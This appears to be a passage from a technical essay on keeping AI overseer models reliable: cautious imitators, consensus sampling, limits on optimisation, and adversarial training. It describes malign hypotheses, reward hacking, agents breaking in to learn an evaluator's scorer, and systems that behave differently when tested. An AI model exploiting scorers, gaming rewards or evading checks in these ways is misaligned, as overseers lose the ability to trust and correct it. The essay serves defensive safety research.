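The imitator did far better in a small simulation. Cohen and colleagues gave it about half a million hypotheses about a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Clients quit if it became clear that the choices no longer matched their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, or on roughly 4% of the occasions when a client needed a restaurant, and no client ever quit. If every hypothesis starts with the same probability, K for this problem is about 2 × 10^50, so the theorem guarantees nothing close to this result. Cohen thinks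 the probability of catastrophe can be kept only slightly above the overseer's. He gave a 75% probability that his bound is loose because of the proof and not the algorithm.

The assumption that the true hypothesis is on the list is harder to defend. In theory the list can include every computer program that runs in a reasonable time, but Cohen and colleagues concede that any computational model of a person will differ somewhat from the person. They hope that a close approximation would give similar protection but have not proved this. The developer must also choose α well below w, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general way to estimate w.

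### A hard case for the number of questions

Christiano, who had earlier tried to formalise learning with catastrophes, gave an example in which the imitator has to ask the overseer too often. Suppose there are N equally probable hypotheses about an overseer who always gives the same answer to the same question, and only one is correct. The imitator faces N decisions. On most of them, a different wrong hypothesis each time predicts the wrong action, and all the others predict the correct one. On one decision, only the true hypothesis predicts the correct action, and all the wrong ones predict the same catastrophic action.

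The imitator cannot identify the dangerous decision, because at every decision one hypothesis disagrees with all the rest. To be safe, it has to ask the overseer every time. Until it reaches the dangerous decision, each answer removes only one hypothesis, so it may need about N questions. Since the true hypothesis has prior probability w = 1/N, the number of questions grows as 1/w. This is essentially the N − 1 limit for learners that never guess.

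Christiano thought that the prior probability w of the correct description of a human was probably below 2^(−10^14), which would make it impossible to ask 1/w questions. Ordinary Bayesian prediction averages over all the hypotheses, and its total error usually grows only with log(1/w) because it can ignore a hypothesis with little weight. A safe imitator has to take into account any hypothesis that might be true.

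Cohen agreed that his algorithm could do no better than 1/w in this example, and that the bound he had proved was worse. Because α must be well below w, K grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. But he considered the example unrealistic. Most wrong hypotheses would make different predictions from the start, so each early answer would rule out a large share of them. The difficulty would begin only when the remaining wrong hypotheses all predicted the overseer well but went wrong at different times.

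Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, sketched an algorithm based on this intuition. Here, a hypothesis is malign if it would predict the overseer correctly until an error could do serious harm. The total prior probability of malign hypotheses is at most m, and the prior probability of the true hypothesis is at least t. Kosoy assumed that there are two possible actions, that the overseer is deterministic, that any predictor built only from non-malign hypotheses is safe, and that asking the overseer is always safe.

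The imitator first discards every hypothesis with a prior probability below t. At each decision, it adds up the prior probabilities of the remaining hypotheses behind each action. It takes the action with the larger total if the lead is more than m, or if no remaining hypothesis predicts the other action. Otherwise it asks the overseer. A lead of more than m is enough because removing every malign hypothesis could not reverse it.

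At first, the remaining hypotheses have a total probability far above m. When the imitator asks, the two sides are almost equal, so the answer removes about half of that total. This can happen only about log(1/m) times. Once the total has fallen to around m, each question still removes at least one hypothesis with a probability of at least t, so about m/t more questions are enough. The total is roughly

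log(1/m) + m/t.

If malign hypotheses have a total probability m of 1% and the true one has a probability w of 1 in a million, this comes to about 10,000 questions, compared with a million under the 1/w rule. In Christiano's example almost every hypothesis is malign, so m is close to 1 and the two counts are nearly equal.

Christiano accepted that this settled the number of questions for a deterministic overseer. For an overseer whose choices vary, he expected about m²/t² questions, because a malign hypothesis could then shift the probabilities slightly instead of making an obvious error. With the same m and t, that would be 100 million.

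His main doubt was whether m/t is small enough, and he thought there was a significant chance that it is 2^100 or more. A common prior halves a program's probability for each extra bit of length. A malign hypothesis 100 bits shorter than the true one would therefore be 2^100 times as probable as the true one. If the hypotheses were a trillion bits long, 100 bits would be only one ten-billionth of their length.

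Cohen expected the difference to favour the true hypothesis, because a malign hypothesis has to predict what the overseer would do and also determine when to depart from it, so the part that predicts the overseer should be shorter on its own. Christiano replied that part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. For example, the shortest description of a person might specify a reasoner that works out how the person behaves.

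Cohen also argued that because some decisions matter more than others, malign hypotheses might err on the same ones, so one question to the overseer could remove many hypotheses. Christiano answered that a well-designed malign hypothesis would avoid erring on decisions where the imitator was likely to ask the overseer. If there were a billion such hypotheses and the overseer could answer fewer than a billion questions, at least one good opportunity for harm would go unchecked.

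Kosoy came to share part of Christiano's concern. A hypothesis has to describe both a world and where in that world the AI system's observations come from. A malign hypothesis might describe an agent that simulates the AI system to influence it. The agent's purpose would explain why the system is facing an important decision, which shortens the second part of the description. Kosoy suggested a prior that doesn't penalize the length of this part, up to a generous limit, provided it is easy to compute. Malign hypotheses would then gain nothing by shortening it. Christiano feared that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior, but Kosoy thought that most flaws would affect m and t similarly and leave their ratio about the same.

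Nobody in the exchange had a way to measure m or t. For an overseer model, m would also have to cover mistakes, not just deliberate harm. A hypothesis that is wrong about one database command can cause the same harmful disagreement, yet Kosoy's sketch assumes that predictors made of such non-malicious hypotheses are safe. Christiano also worried that asking might not always be safe, because many AI systems might all stop to wait for people at the same moment.

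### Learning from similar cases

The learner in Plaut, Zhu and Russell's *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) instead asks for help when a case is unlike those it has already asked about. It needs no prior, but it needs a known class of policies that includes the overseer's.

Let μ(x, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in case x. The probability of avoiding catastrophe over a whole run is the product of these values. Regret is the overseer's product minus the learner's, which is the extra risk of catastrophe from using the learner. Most work on online learning allows total losses to keep growing as long as the average loss per decision approaches zero. Plaut and colleagues require the total extra risk to approach zero as the number of decisions T grows, while the share of decisions on which the learner asks also approaches zero.

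Their key assumption is local generalisation, which means that knowledge carries over between similar cases:

|μ(x, H(x)) − μ(x, H(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

Here H(x) is the overseer's action in case x, and L is a constant. If the learner copies what the overseer did in a similar case, the added risk is at most L times the distance between the two cases.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that any learner that asks the overseer about a share of its decisions approaching zero can have a worst-case regret that approaches 1. Their proof divides the cases into many small sections, where knowing the safe action in one section gives no information about the safe action in any other. A learner that asks too rarely never asks about most sections and has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over many decisions catastrophe becomes almost certain,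 even though the overseer would have avoided it.

The positive result therefore also requires the overseer's policy to come from a class simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless, even if an adversary picks the cases (finite Littlestone dimension). A weaker condition, finite VC dimension, is enough if the cases can't be too concentrated on a few inputs.

The learner then gives each policy a weight, updates the weights after questions it asks at random, and usually follows a policy drawn according to those weights. This keeps disagreements with the overseer rare. Before acting, it also looks for the closest earlier case in which the overseer took the same action. If that case is too far away, it asks the overseer. This keeps the added risk of each disagreement small.

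If n numbers describe each case, regret is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is at most of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms and constants. The table shows the factor by which the number of decisions must grow, according to these bounds, to reduce each measure to a tenth.

| Numbers describing a case | For a tenth of the regret | For a tenth of the share of questions |
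|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^3 | 10^6 |
| 10 | 10^21 | 10^42 |
| 100 | 10^201 | 10^402 |

The result shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but the bounds are useful in practice only when a few numbers can describe a case. The internal representations of language models typically have thousands of dimensions.

Local generalisation is also doubtful where small differences matter a great deal. The commands that delete a test database and the production database may differ by one word. If the distance between them is 0.01 and copying the overseer's approval from one to the other makes catastrophe certain, L is at least 100. The bound on regret grows in proportion to L. The learner doesn't need to know L, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that an existing detector of unfamiliar inputs could supply the distances, but that detector would have to treat the two commands as very different. Some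 assumption like local generalisation is necessary, because Plaut and colleagues also prove that a learner can't avoid every mistake, even with a simple policy class and well-spread cases.

A learner that only avoids catastrophe may achieve very little. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds the goal of earning reward in an environment where some actions can't be undone. Its example has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and no learner can tell which is which without help. With help and local generalisation, the average gap between the learner's reward and the overseer's approaches zero, as does the share of decisions on which the learner asks for help. This result is weaker than the one for catastrophe because the total gap may keep growing.

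According to the 2025 paper, two earlier papers, one by Kosoy, had proved similar results only for environments with finitely many states, where the learner could eventually ask about every state. Kosoy's learner could, however, outperform the overseer, as long as the overseer took only safe actions and sometimes took the best one.

### From many hypotheses to one network

Training a neural network usually produces a single hypothesis that fits the data. Christiano compared it to searching for the most probable hypothesis and ignoring the rest. These methods rely on differences between the predictions of several hypotheses, which a single network can't provide, and ordinary training doesn't reveal which other hypotheses would fit the data equally well. Christiano also pointed out that running all the hypotheses Kosoy's method needs could multiply the computation by about m/t.

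Developers can train several networks and ask the overseer when the networks disagree. Cohen and colleagues mention a 2019 experiment by Menda and colleagues in which this kind of method made an imitator more robust, though in an environment that restarted. But a handful of networks trained on the same labels may all make the same mistake, and then the overseer isn't asked. Kosoy suggested searching more actively by training a second model to give the opposite prediction and checking whether it fits the data almost as easily. This was only an idea, and training a new model for every doubtful case would take a lot of compute.

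A more recent method drops the requirement that any model be exactly right. In consensus sampling, which Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, introduced, a developer has k generative models and believes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It then works out how probable that output is under each of the k models and accepts it with probability

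(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If the algorithm rejects an output, it tries again, and after R rejections it gives no answer. For any set of unsafe outputs, the probability of producing one is at most R times the average probability across the s safest models. The developer doesn't have to define which outputs are unsafe or be able to recognise them. With s = 1 and R = 1, the algorithm gives each output the lowest probability that any of the models assigns it, just as Cohen's imitator does with its leading hypotheses.

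Suppose three overseer models judge a dangerous command, two refusing it with certainty and one approving it with certainty. With s = 2, the algorithm never accepts "approve", and in each round it accepts "refuse" half the time. Within ten rounds, it refuses the command in all but about 1 in 1,000 runs, and it can escalate the rest. If two of the models mistakenly approve the command, the algorithm approves it just as reliably. Setting s to 1 would prevent this, but the algorithm would escalate every case where models this certain disagreed.

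The method works well for short verdicts, such as "approve" or "refuse", because models can easily agree on them. It works much less well for long answers, because even safe models may give very different probabilities to the same text, and the algorithm then seldom answers. Kalai and colleagues tested it on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its images. With R = 4, the algorithm answered every prompt and never returned an image with a hidden number. With so few prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%, and the researchers deliberately kept the attack simple. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that an attacker who controls the unsafe models can greatly weaken consensus sampling. It proposes a variant that tracks rejected outputs and excludes models that appear unsafe for a particular task.

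The assumption that s of the overseer models are safe has to hold on each case separately. Model A looks safe on average because it makes a costly error only once in 100,000 cases, but it is certain to be wrong on that case. Consensus sampling helps on that case only if enough of the other models are right, and models trained on the same human labels may well fail together, as redundant programs do.

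## Does a bound survive when another system is optimised against the model?

Model A's serious error stays at 1 case in 100,000 only while nothing makes those cases more common. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes in *UK AISI's Alignment Team: Research Agenda* (2025) that learning theory usually guarantees a success rate of 1 − ε and treats the remaining failures as random draws from the data, whereas the worst case for safety is an AI system capable enough to choose where those failures fall. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a July evaluation seemed to do so mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

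A system can exploit the overseer model's errors without intending to. Reinforcement learning makes outputs that the overseer model scores highly more common, including those it scores highly by mistake, as in the training run that collapsed into empty answers.

Developers measure the overseer model S on a reference distribution D of cases, each consisting of a situation and an action, such as a prompt and its answer. When they train or select a system using S's scores, the actions change, and S faces a new distribution Q, called the induced distribution. Let B be the set of serious disagreements, with D(B) = ε. If optimisation is unlimited, Q(B) can reach 1, because a system that only maximises the score will always produce cases in B if S scores those highest. Developers therefore limit how far Q can move from D, and the protection this gives depends heavily on how they measure the distance.

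### How far each limit lets a rare failure rise

The simplest limit is on the density ratio, which means that no case may become more than c times as probable as before:

Q(x) ≤ c D(x) for every x, so Q(B) ≤ cε.

Summing the first inequality over all the cases in B gives the second. The density-ratio limit also means that the average cost is at most the CVaR over the worst 1/c of reference cases. For Model A with c = 1,000, this CVaR is about 1,001.

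Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) builds this limit into the choice of action. It considers the actions that a trusted reference policy might take, keeps the fraction p with the highest scores, and draws one at random in proportion to its original probability. Each remaining action becomes 1/p times as probable, so c = 1/p. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1% can raise the probability of a failure from 1 in 100,000 to at most 1 in 1,000. This holds even if all of S's errors are among the highest scores.

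Best-of-n selection is more common. The system produces n answers independently and S picks the one with the highest score. The winner can be in B only if at least one of the n answers is, so

Q(B) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ nε.

If S scores the answers in B above all others, picking the best of 1,000 therefore raises the probability of failure from 1 in 100,000 to about 1%. If developers then train the system to reproduce its selected answers and pick the best of 1,000 again, c becomes a million and the probability of failure can reach 99.995%.

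Most reinforcement learning on language models instead limits or penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average of the log density ratio:

KL(Q‖D) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/D(x)).

With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Merging cases into two groups, B and everything else, can't increase the divergence. If q is the new probability of B and k is the limit, then

q ln(q/ε) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε)) ≤ k.

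For ε = 1 in 100,000 and k = 5 nats, the largest q that satisfies this is about 49%. A system reaches it by making every case in B about 49,000 times as probable and every other case about half as probable. This stays within the KL limit because KL depends only on the logarithm of the increase.

The chi-squared divergence penalises large increases much more heavily:

χ²(Q‖D) = Σ D(x) (Q(x)/D(x) − 1)².

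By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of any quantity f can rise by at most its standard deviation under D times √χ². If f is 1 in B and 0 elsewhere, this gives

q ≤ ε + √(χ² ε(1 − ε)).

A chi-squared limit of 147 lets the same failure rise to about 3.8%. Any system within this limit is also within 5 nats, because KL is never more than ln(1 + χ²). But a system within 5 nats can exceed the chi-squared limit, as does the system that reaches 49%, which has a chi-squared divergence of about 24,000.

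The next table adds the benefit each limit allows, measured as the largest rise in S's average score. It gives the rise in standard deviations, assuming that scores on the reference distribution are normally distributed.

| Limit | Probability of the failure, at most | Rise in average score, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 | 1.0% | 3.2 |
| KL of 5 nats | 49% | 3.2 |
| Chi-squared of 147 | 3.8% | 2.9 |

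The two limits allow nearly the same improvement in score, but the worst failure probability is about 50 times higher under the KL limit than under best-of-n. A system that maximises its score may not reach the KL limit's worst case of 49%. If the failures are exactly the top 1 in 100,000 of normally distributed scores, the system with the highest average score under a limit of 5 nats produces them 13.5% of the time. This rate approaches 49% as S scores the failures further above everything else.

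Collecting more labels does little to tighten the bound under a loose KL limit. Suppose a developer could show that the failure had a probability of 1 in a billion on the reference distribution. Best of 1,000 could raise that to at most 1 in a million, and the chi-squared limit would allow at most 0.04%, but a KL limit of 5 nats would still allow 27%. To keep the failure below 1% under the 5-nat limit, its original probability would have to be about 1 in 10^220.

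Tightening the limit works better. To keep the probability of a failure from rising from 1 in 100,000 to more than 1%, the developer could limit the density ratio to 1,000, chi-squared to 10 or KL to 0.059 nats. If scores are normally distributed, these limits allow the average score to rise by 3.4, 1.9 and 0.34 standard deviations respectively. The density-ratio limit is best here because it directly rules out what the developer needs to prevent, which is a very large increase in the probability of a rare case.

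These figures all assume that the system handles a single case. Over a run of many actions, density ratios multiply and KL divergences add. Picking the best of two actions at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence 1,024 times as probable, and a KL divergence of half a nat per step adds up to 5 nats over ten steps. The figures also assume that the system's actions don't change which situations arise. If they do, the developer has to limit how far the distribution of whole runs shifts, not just the choice of action in each situation.

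### When the highest scores are mostly errors

The 49% figure concerns the probability of a failure. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) instead studies what happens to average value when scores have no upper limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. In the paper, the score U is V + X, where V is true value and X is the reward model's error.

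Their result depends on whether scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. If scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit has an arbitrarily high average score. The construction moves a probability of about c/t to scores above t. As t grows, the average gain stays at c or more, while the KL divergence falls to zero.

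Suppose the reference policy's scores start at 1 and exceed t with probability 1/t³. Scores above a million then occur once in 10^18 answers. A policy that produces such an answer once in 100,000 times, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, raises its average score by 15 with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. If true value is light-tailed, so small a divergence can barely change its average, so almost all of the gain is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although in their theorem the system ends up no better than the reference policy rather than worse than it.

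The same theorem has a more worrying implication for costs. If the costs of S's disagreements are heavy-tailed and have no ceiling, no KL limit above zero bounds the average cost. The severities in *ERRORQUAKE* were heavy-tailed, but they came from a scale with a ceiling. If costs have a ceiling of M, their average can't exceed M.

The paper's positive result needs stronger assumptions. If V and X are both light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty makes average true value grow without limit. This can fail without independence. For example, if V is normally distributed, X could be zero except for mediocre answers, those with V between −1 and 1, where it can be large but averages zero. The score is then unbiased at every level of V, but nearly all of the very highest scores go to mediocre answers with large errors, and true value stops improving however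 strong the selection.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 random token strings, and Starling also scored 16,000 strings written by Llama 7B-chat. Most results looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched directly for strings with high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have raised its average score by less than 0.03 while using 13.35 nats of KL divergence, so these strings were no use for getting a high score under a KL limit.

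That is mildly reassuring about these two models, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. Light-tailed scores also don't prevent ordinary overoptimisation. In experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues (2023), true performance began to fall once KL divergence grew too large. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because error and true value are not independent.

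Developers can avoid heavy tails by giving S a bounded score, such as a number from 0 to 1 or a yes/no verdict. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can misstate the goal when real gains and losses are heavy-tailed, as in share trading, because the system would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one. A bounded score also leaves the 49% figure unchanged, which is calculated only from probabilities.

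### Chi-squared limits in theory and practice

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the fact that designers choose a score because it tracks what they want in ordinary behaviour. In the paper's traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, and the true goal is short journey times. Average speed is a sensible score because, when people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journey times. But a system trained to maximise average speed blocked the motorway's entry ramps. Traffic on the motorway moved quickly, while the cars on the ramps never reached their destinations.

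They define a good proxy as a score whose correlation r with true reward is above zero on the reference policy's states and actions. Measured in standard deviations, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with it. The average error can rise by at most √χ², and rearranging gives their main theorem:

true gain ≥ (1/r) (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

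Suppose r is 0.9 and proxy scores are normally distributed. At a chi-squared divergence of 147, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the proxy rises by more than 5.3 standard deviations, but it can rise by at most 2.9. At a divergence of 10, it can rise by up to 1.9, which is enough to guarantee a true gain of about 0.6 standard deviations. The theorem bounds average true reward, so a system could satisfy the bound and still cause a rare disaster if other gains made up for the loss.

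The divergence here compares the policies' occupancy measures, meaning the states and actions each policy reaches over a whole run. The usual measure compares only the choice of action in each state, so limiting it can miss large changes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the score included the price of insulin. A policy that was slightly more likely to give a little less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy by the usual measure, yet the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

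Laidlaw and colleagues compared these limits on five tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | No limit | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
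| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Optimisation without a limit did badly on every task. On insulin dosing, moving the limit from actions to occupancy helped more than replacing KL with chi-squared, but in the game, replacing KL with chi-squared helped more. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, limits on actions and occupancy are equivalent. On the pandemic task, a KL limit on states alone scored −10.24, better than anything in the table.

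The researchers tested the limits under favourable conditions. For each limit, the table reports the strength that gave the highest true reward, but a developer couldn't observe true reward in practice. The researchers also had to estimate occupancy with a second network, so the theorem's guarantee holds only as far as that estimate is accurate. In the chatbot test, they used a larger reward model in place of the human, and didn't train directly on it because enough optimisation could exploit it too.

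The case for chi-squared also applies to penalties, which developers use more often than fixed limits. With a penalty, the system maximises its score minus β times its divergence from the reference policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, compared the resulting density ratios for scores between 0 and R. With a KL penalty, the ratio can reach e^(R/β). Adding a chi-squared penalty limits it to 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor.

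If R/β is 10, the ratios are about 22,000 and 11. Suppose S gives its top score to a failure of probability 1 in 100,000 and the bottom score to everything else. The best policy under the KL penalty then chooses the failure 18% of the time. Under the chi-squared penalty, the probability of failure is around 1 in 9,000, again up to a constant factor. A chi-squared penalty on a bounded score therefore works much like a quantilizer.

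Huang and colleagues use this to build χPO, a training method that changes one line of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which is a common way to train on human preferences without a separate reward model. They prove that χPO's average reward approaches that of any policy that the training data cover well. DPO has no such guarantee unless the data cover every policy it might learn. The proof assumes that preferences follow a standard statistical model (Bradley–Terry), that the network can represent the best policy under the penalty, and that implicit rewards are bounded. The bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 22,000 for R = 5. Like the theorem on correlated proxies, the bound applies to average reward, so any limit on the tail has to come from the density ratio.

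### Accurate scores and bad choices

A more accurate reward model may not remove the need for such limits. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) examined when low error on the training distribution leads to low regret, the gap in true reward between the best policy and the learned one. They attribute most of the mismatch between error and regret to the change in distribution that optimisation causes.

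Fluri and colleagues prove that worst-case regret is low if the expected test error is low enough. But they also show that for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions on which optimisation still leads to a bad policy, and that similar problems persist with the penalties used on language models.

A model with a very small average error can still allow a large loss when another system is optimised against it. Suppose the model S scores every answer correctly except one, which has a probability of 1 in a million and which S overrates by 1 point. The average error is a millionth of a point, but a system that always gives that answer can lose up to a full point. Ruling this out from average error alone would require an average error below a millionth of a point. Individual answers from a language model are usually far rarer than 1 in a million, so the average error would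 have to be far lower still, and no realistic test could establish that.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculated the unavoidable loss when a system has to choose answers with an imperfect reward model. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the reference distribution, and compare the system with a good policy whose chi-squared divergence from the reference is χ². For any selection method, there is a situation consistent with these figures in which the system falls short of the good policy by at least

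¼ e √(1 + χ²).

The result applies when the chi-squared divergence is at least 15. If the reward model's typical error is 0.1 and the divergence is 147, the shortfall is 0.3, three times the typical error. No algorithm can avoid this shortfall, because the scores don't contain the information needed to tell the situations apart.

Best-of-n can come close to this limit if the developer picks the right n and no good answer is too rare under the reference policy. A larger n than that provably makes the results worse, because a larger sample is more likely to include an answer that S overrates. In an experiment on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy first rose with n and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

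Huang and colleagues propose an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, which uses rejection sampling to approximate the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. Past a certain point, extra samples no longer change the policy being approximated, so performance doesn't decline as n grows. In the same experiment, accuracy rose and then levelled off. The developer still has to choose the strength of the penalty, and the guarantee is for average reward, so it doesn't directly bound failures of probability 1 in 100,000.

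### When the reference policy is itself a model

So far, the reference policy has been one the developer trusts. For language models, it is usually an imitator, a network trained to predict what people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* whether a system that stays close to an imitator also stays close to the person it imitates.

The bound may not survive, because KL divergence depends on direction. Suppose a person never deletes backups, but the imitator's uncertainty leaves that action with a probability of 1 in 1,000. A system that matches the imitator exactly, including deleting backups 1 time in 1,000, has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person. Training ensures that the imitator gives high enough probability to what the person does, but does much less to limit the probability it gives to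 things the person would never do.

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an ideal imitator, one that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. For any hypothesis that fits the data, a second hypothesis can make the same predictions until some new kind of event occurs, then predict that the person will maximise reward. No evidence from before the event can separate the two, so if the switch adds Δ bits to the program, the second hypothesis keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. A system optimised against the imitator can therefore wait for the event and then follow the reward-maximising policy for a total penalty of about Δ bits.

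If the switch took 50 bits, for example, the total KL divergence would be about 35 nats over the rest of the system's life, however long that was. More human data would help only by including simple events that would otherwise be new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so the safe KL limit barely rises as data is added.

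The experiment tested for the same pattern in a real language model. Mixtral, an open model, played both a teacher and a student. A reinforcement-learning agent then took over the teacher's part and earned reward when a second model classified the student's replies as positive in sentiment. A fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation limited how far the agent could diverge from the original Mixtral.

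The agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward each time. The agent used most of its KL budget on the first few empty replies. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the original teacher over the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of comparisons and over the 20-nat agent in 88.7%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, so a small KL divergence per token does not show that the agent is safe.

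This supports the claim that an agent can exploit an imitator's uncertainty about simple behaviour, but it doesn't test the whole theorem. Mixtral is far from an ideal imitator, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximising reward. The researchers also ran only a few agents, and dropped one of the four with a 10-nat budget because it had not learned to earn much reward.

As a remedy, they suggest measuring KL from the cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proposed in 2021. As long as the true hypothesis stays in the imitator's leading group, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. A KL limit measured from the imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same limit measured from the person. When no action fits within the limit, the system has to stop and ask.

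As with the cautious imitator itself, the protection is strong only for actions that the person would never take. Cohen and colleagues write that a KL limit keeps very unlikely outcomes very unlikely, but this holds only if the limit is tight enough. With a limit of 5 nats, the probability of an action that the person takes once in 100,000 times could still rise to 49%. They argue that a limit on total variation distance would be worse, because it lets even impossible actions become possible. Nobody has yet found a practical way to approximate the cautious imitator, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on a small group of networks where catastrophe is possible.

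### Tight limits or fresh labels

A limit on optimisation restricts rare excellent solutions as well as rare disasters. If the reference policy would find an excellent solution once in 100,000 attempts, best-of-1,000 sampling can produce it at most about 1% of the time, the same as for an equally rare failure. A KL limit of 5 nats can allow the solution's probability to rise to 49%, which helps explain why developers like KL. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach may hold back systems that could far outperform people, and aim for performance that is decently superhuman but not catastrophic.

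Tight limits therefore suit tasks where the reference policy already produces good answers fairly often and S only has to select one, but they suit discovery much less well. A developer could use a loose limit when S proposes ideas in a sandbox and a tight one when its actions have irreversible effects.

The alternative is to measure S again on the induced distribution. If the developer freezes the optimised system, draws new cases from its work and has people label them, the bound of 3/n from the original test applies to those cases with no multiplier. To show from the reference distribution that costly disagreements occur at most once in 100,000 cases after best-of-1,000 selection, the developer would need 300 million labels with no failures, because the original rate would have to be 1,000 times lower. Labelling the selected answers directly would take 300,000. Under a chi-squared limit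 of 147, working from the reference distribution would take about 4 trillion labels.

If a fresh test finds failures, the developer can add them to S's training data, retrain S and optimise the system against the new version. But this creates another induced distribution, which requires another test. At 300,000 labels a round, ten rounds would take 3 million labels. Huang and colleagues (2024) note that continuing feedback reduces overoptimisation but is often too costly to collect.

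Retraining works well in Christiano's low-stakes settings, where the harm done before each correction is small. UK AISI also expects retraining to help with changes in distribution, but not to be enough on its own where a single dishonest output could be dangerous. For those cases, AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single one decides the result. That could work for estimates or recommendations, but it is less clear how it would work for actions such as deleting a database.

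Repeated patching may also select for failures that people don't notice. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this as an open problem. When developers fix each exploit they catch, the ones that remain are likely to be harder to catch, and new labels can't reveal an exploit that fools the labellers. No one has a theory of how strong this selection effect is.

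The same agenda describes a problem that arises even when every verdict is correct. Many programs may satisfy a request, and a misaligned system could consistently choose those that make a later attack easier. S would be right to approve each program if the overseer would also approve it. The harm would come from the pattern of choices, which a test of individual verdicts doesn't measure.

A fresh test also requires the system to behave the same way whether or not people are checking. If it can recognise a test, the labelled cases are no longer a random sample of its later work. Best-of-n and quantilizers have an advantage because the sampling procedure enforces the density ratio, whatever S prefers. They still need a trustworthy error rate for the reference policy. A developer could therefore combine the two approaches by testing a frozen system on 300,000 cases, then allowing only mild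 selection among its answers. If the test finds no serious disagreements and later cases come from the same distribution, picking the best of ten answers can raise the bound from 1 in 100,000 to at most 1 in 10,000.

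## Can rare failures be searched out and trained away?

In adversarial training, which Christiano proposed in 2016, an adversary searches for the overseer model's failures, developers train the model on the failures found, and the two steps repeat. This makes overseer models harder to fool, but no published experiment seems to have produced one that a determined adversary can't fool.

### Three routes to better worst-case behaviour

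In 2018, Christiano described two approaches besides adversarial training. Verification means proving mathematically that no input causes a failure. Transparency means understanding a network's internal workings well enough to see when it would fail. He expected all three to be very difficult, and thought the problem of worst-case performance was one of the most likely reasons that AI alignment might be impossible with current machine-learning methods.

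Christiano's main target was malign failures, in which a system stays competent but works towards an unintended goal. In a benign failure, the system meets an unfamiliar case and handles it badly. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to rule out benign failures in the worst case. Most errors of an overseer model are benign, but he noted that the distinction can break down. If another system searches for whatever best satisfies a person's predicted preferences, and the prediction is slightly wrong, that system's intelligence works against the person.

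Adversarial training fails when the adversary misses something. Christiano gave the example of a search that takes 2^N seconds to find the Nth failure. Finding the 25th failure would take about a year, and a thousand times as much computing power would find only about ten more. The real world is far more complex than any training process, so it will produce failures the adversary never found.

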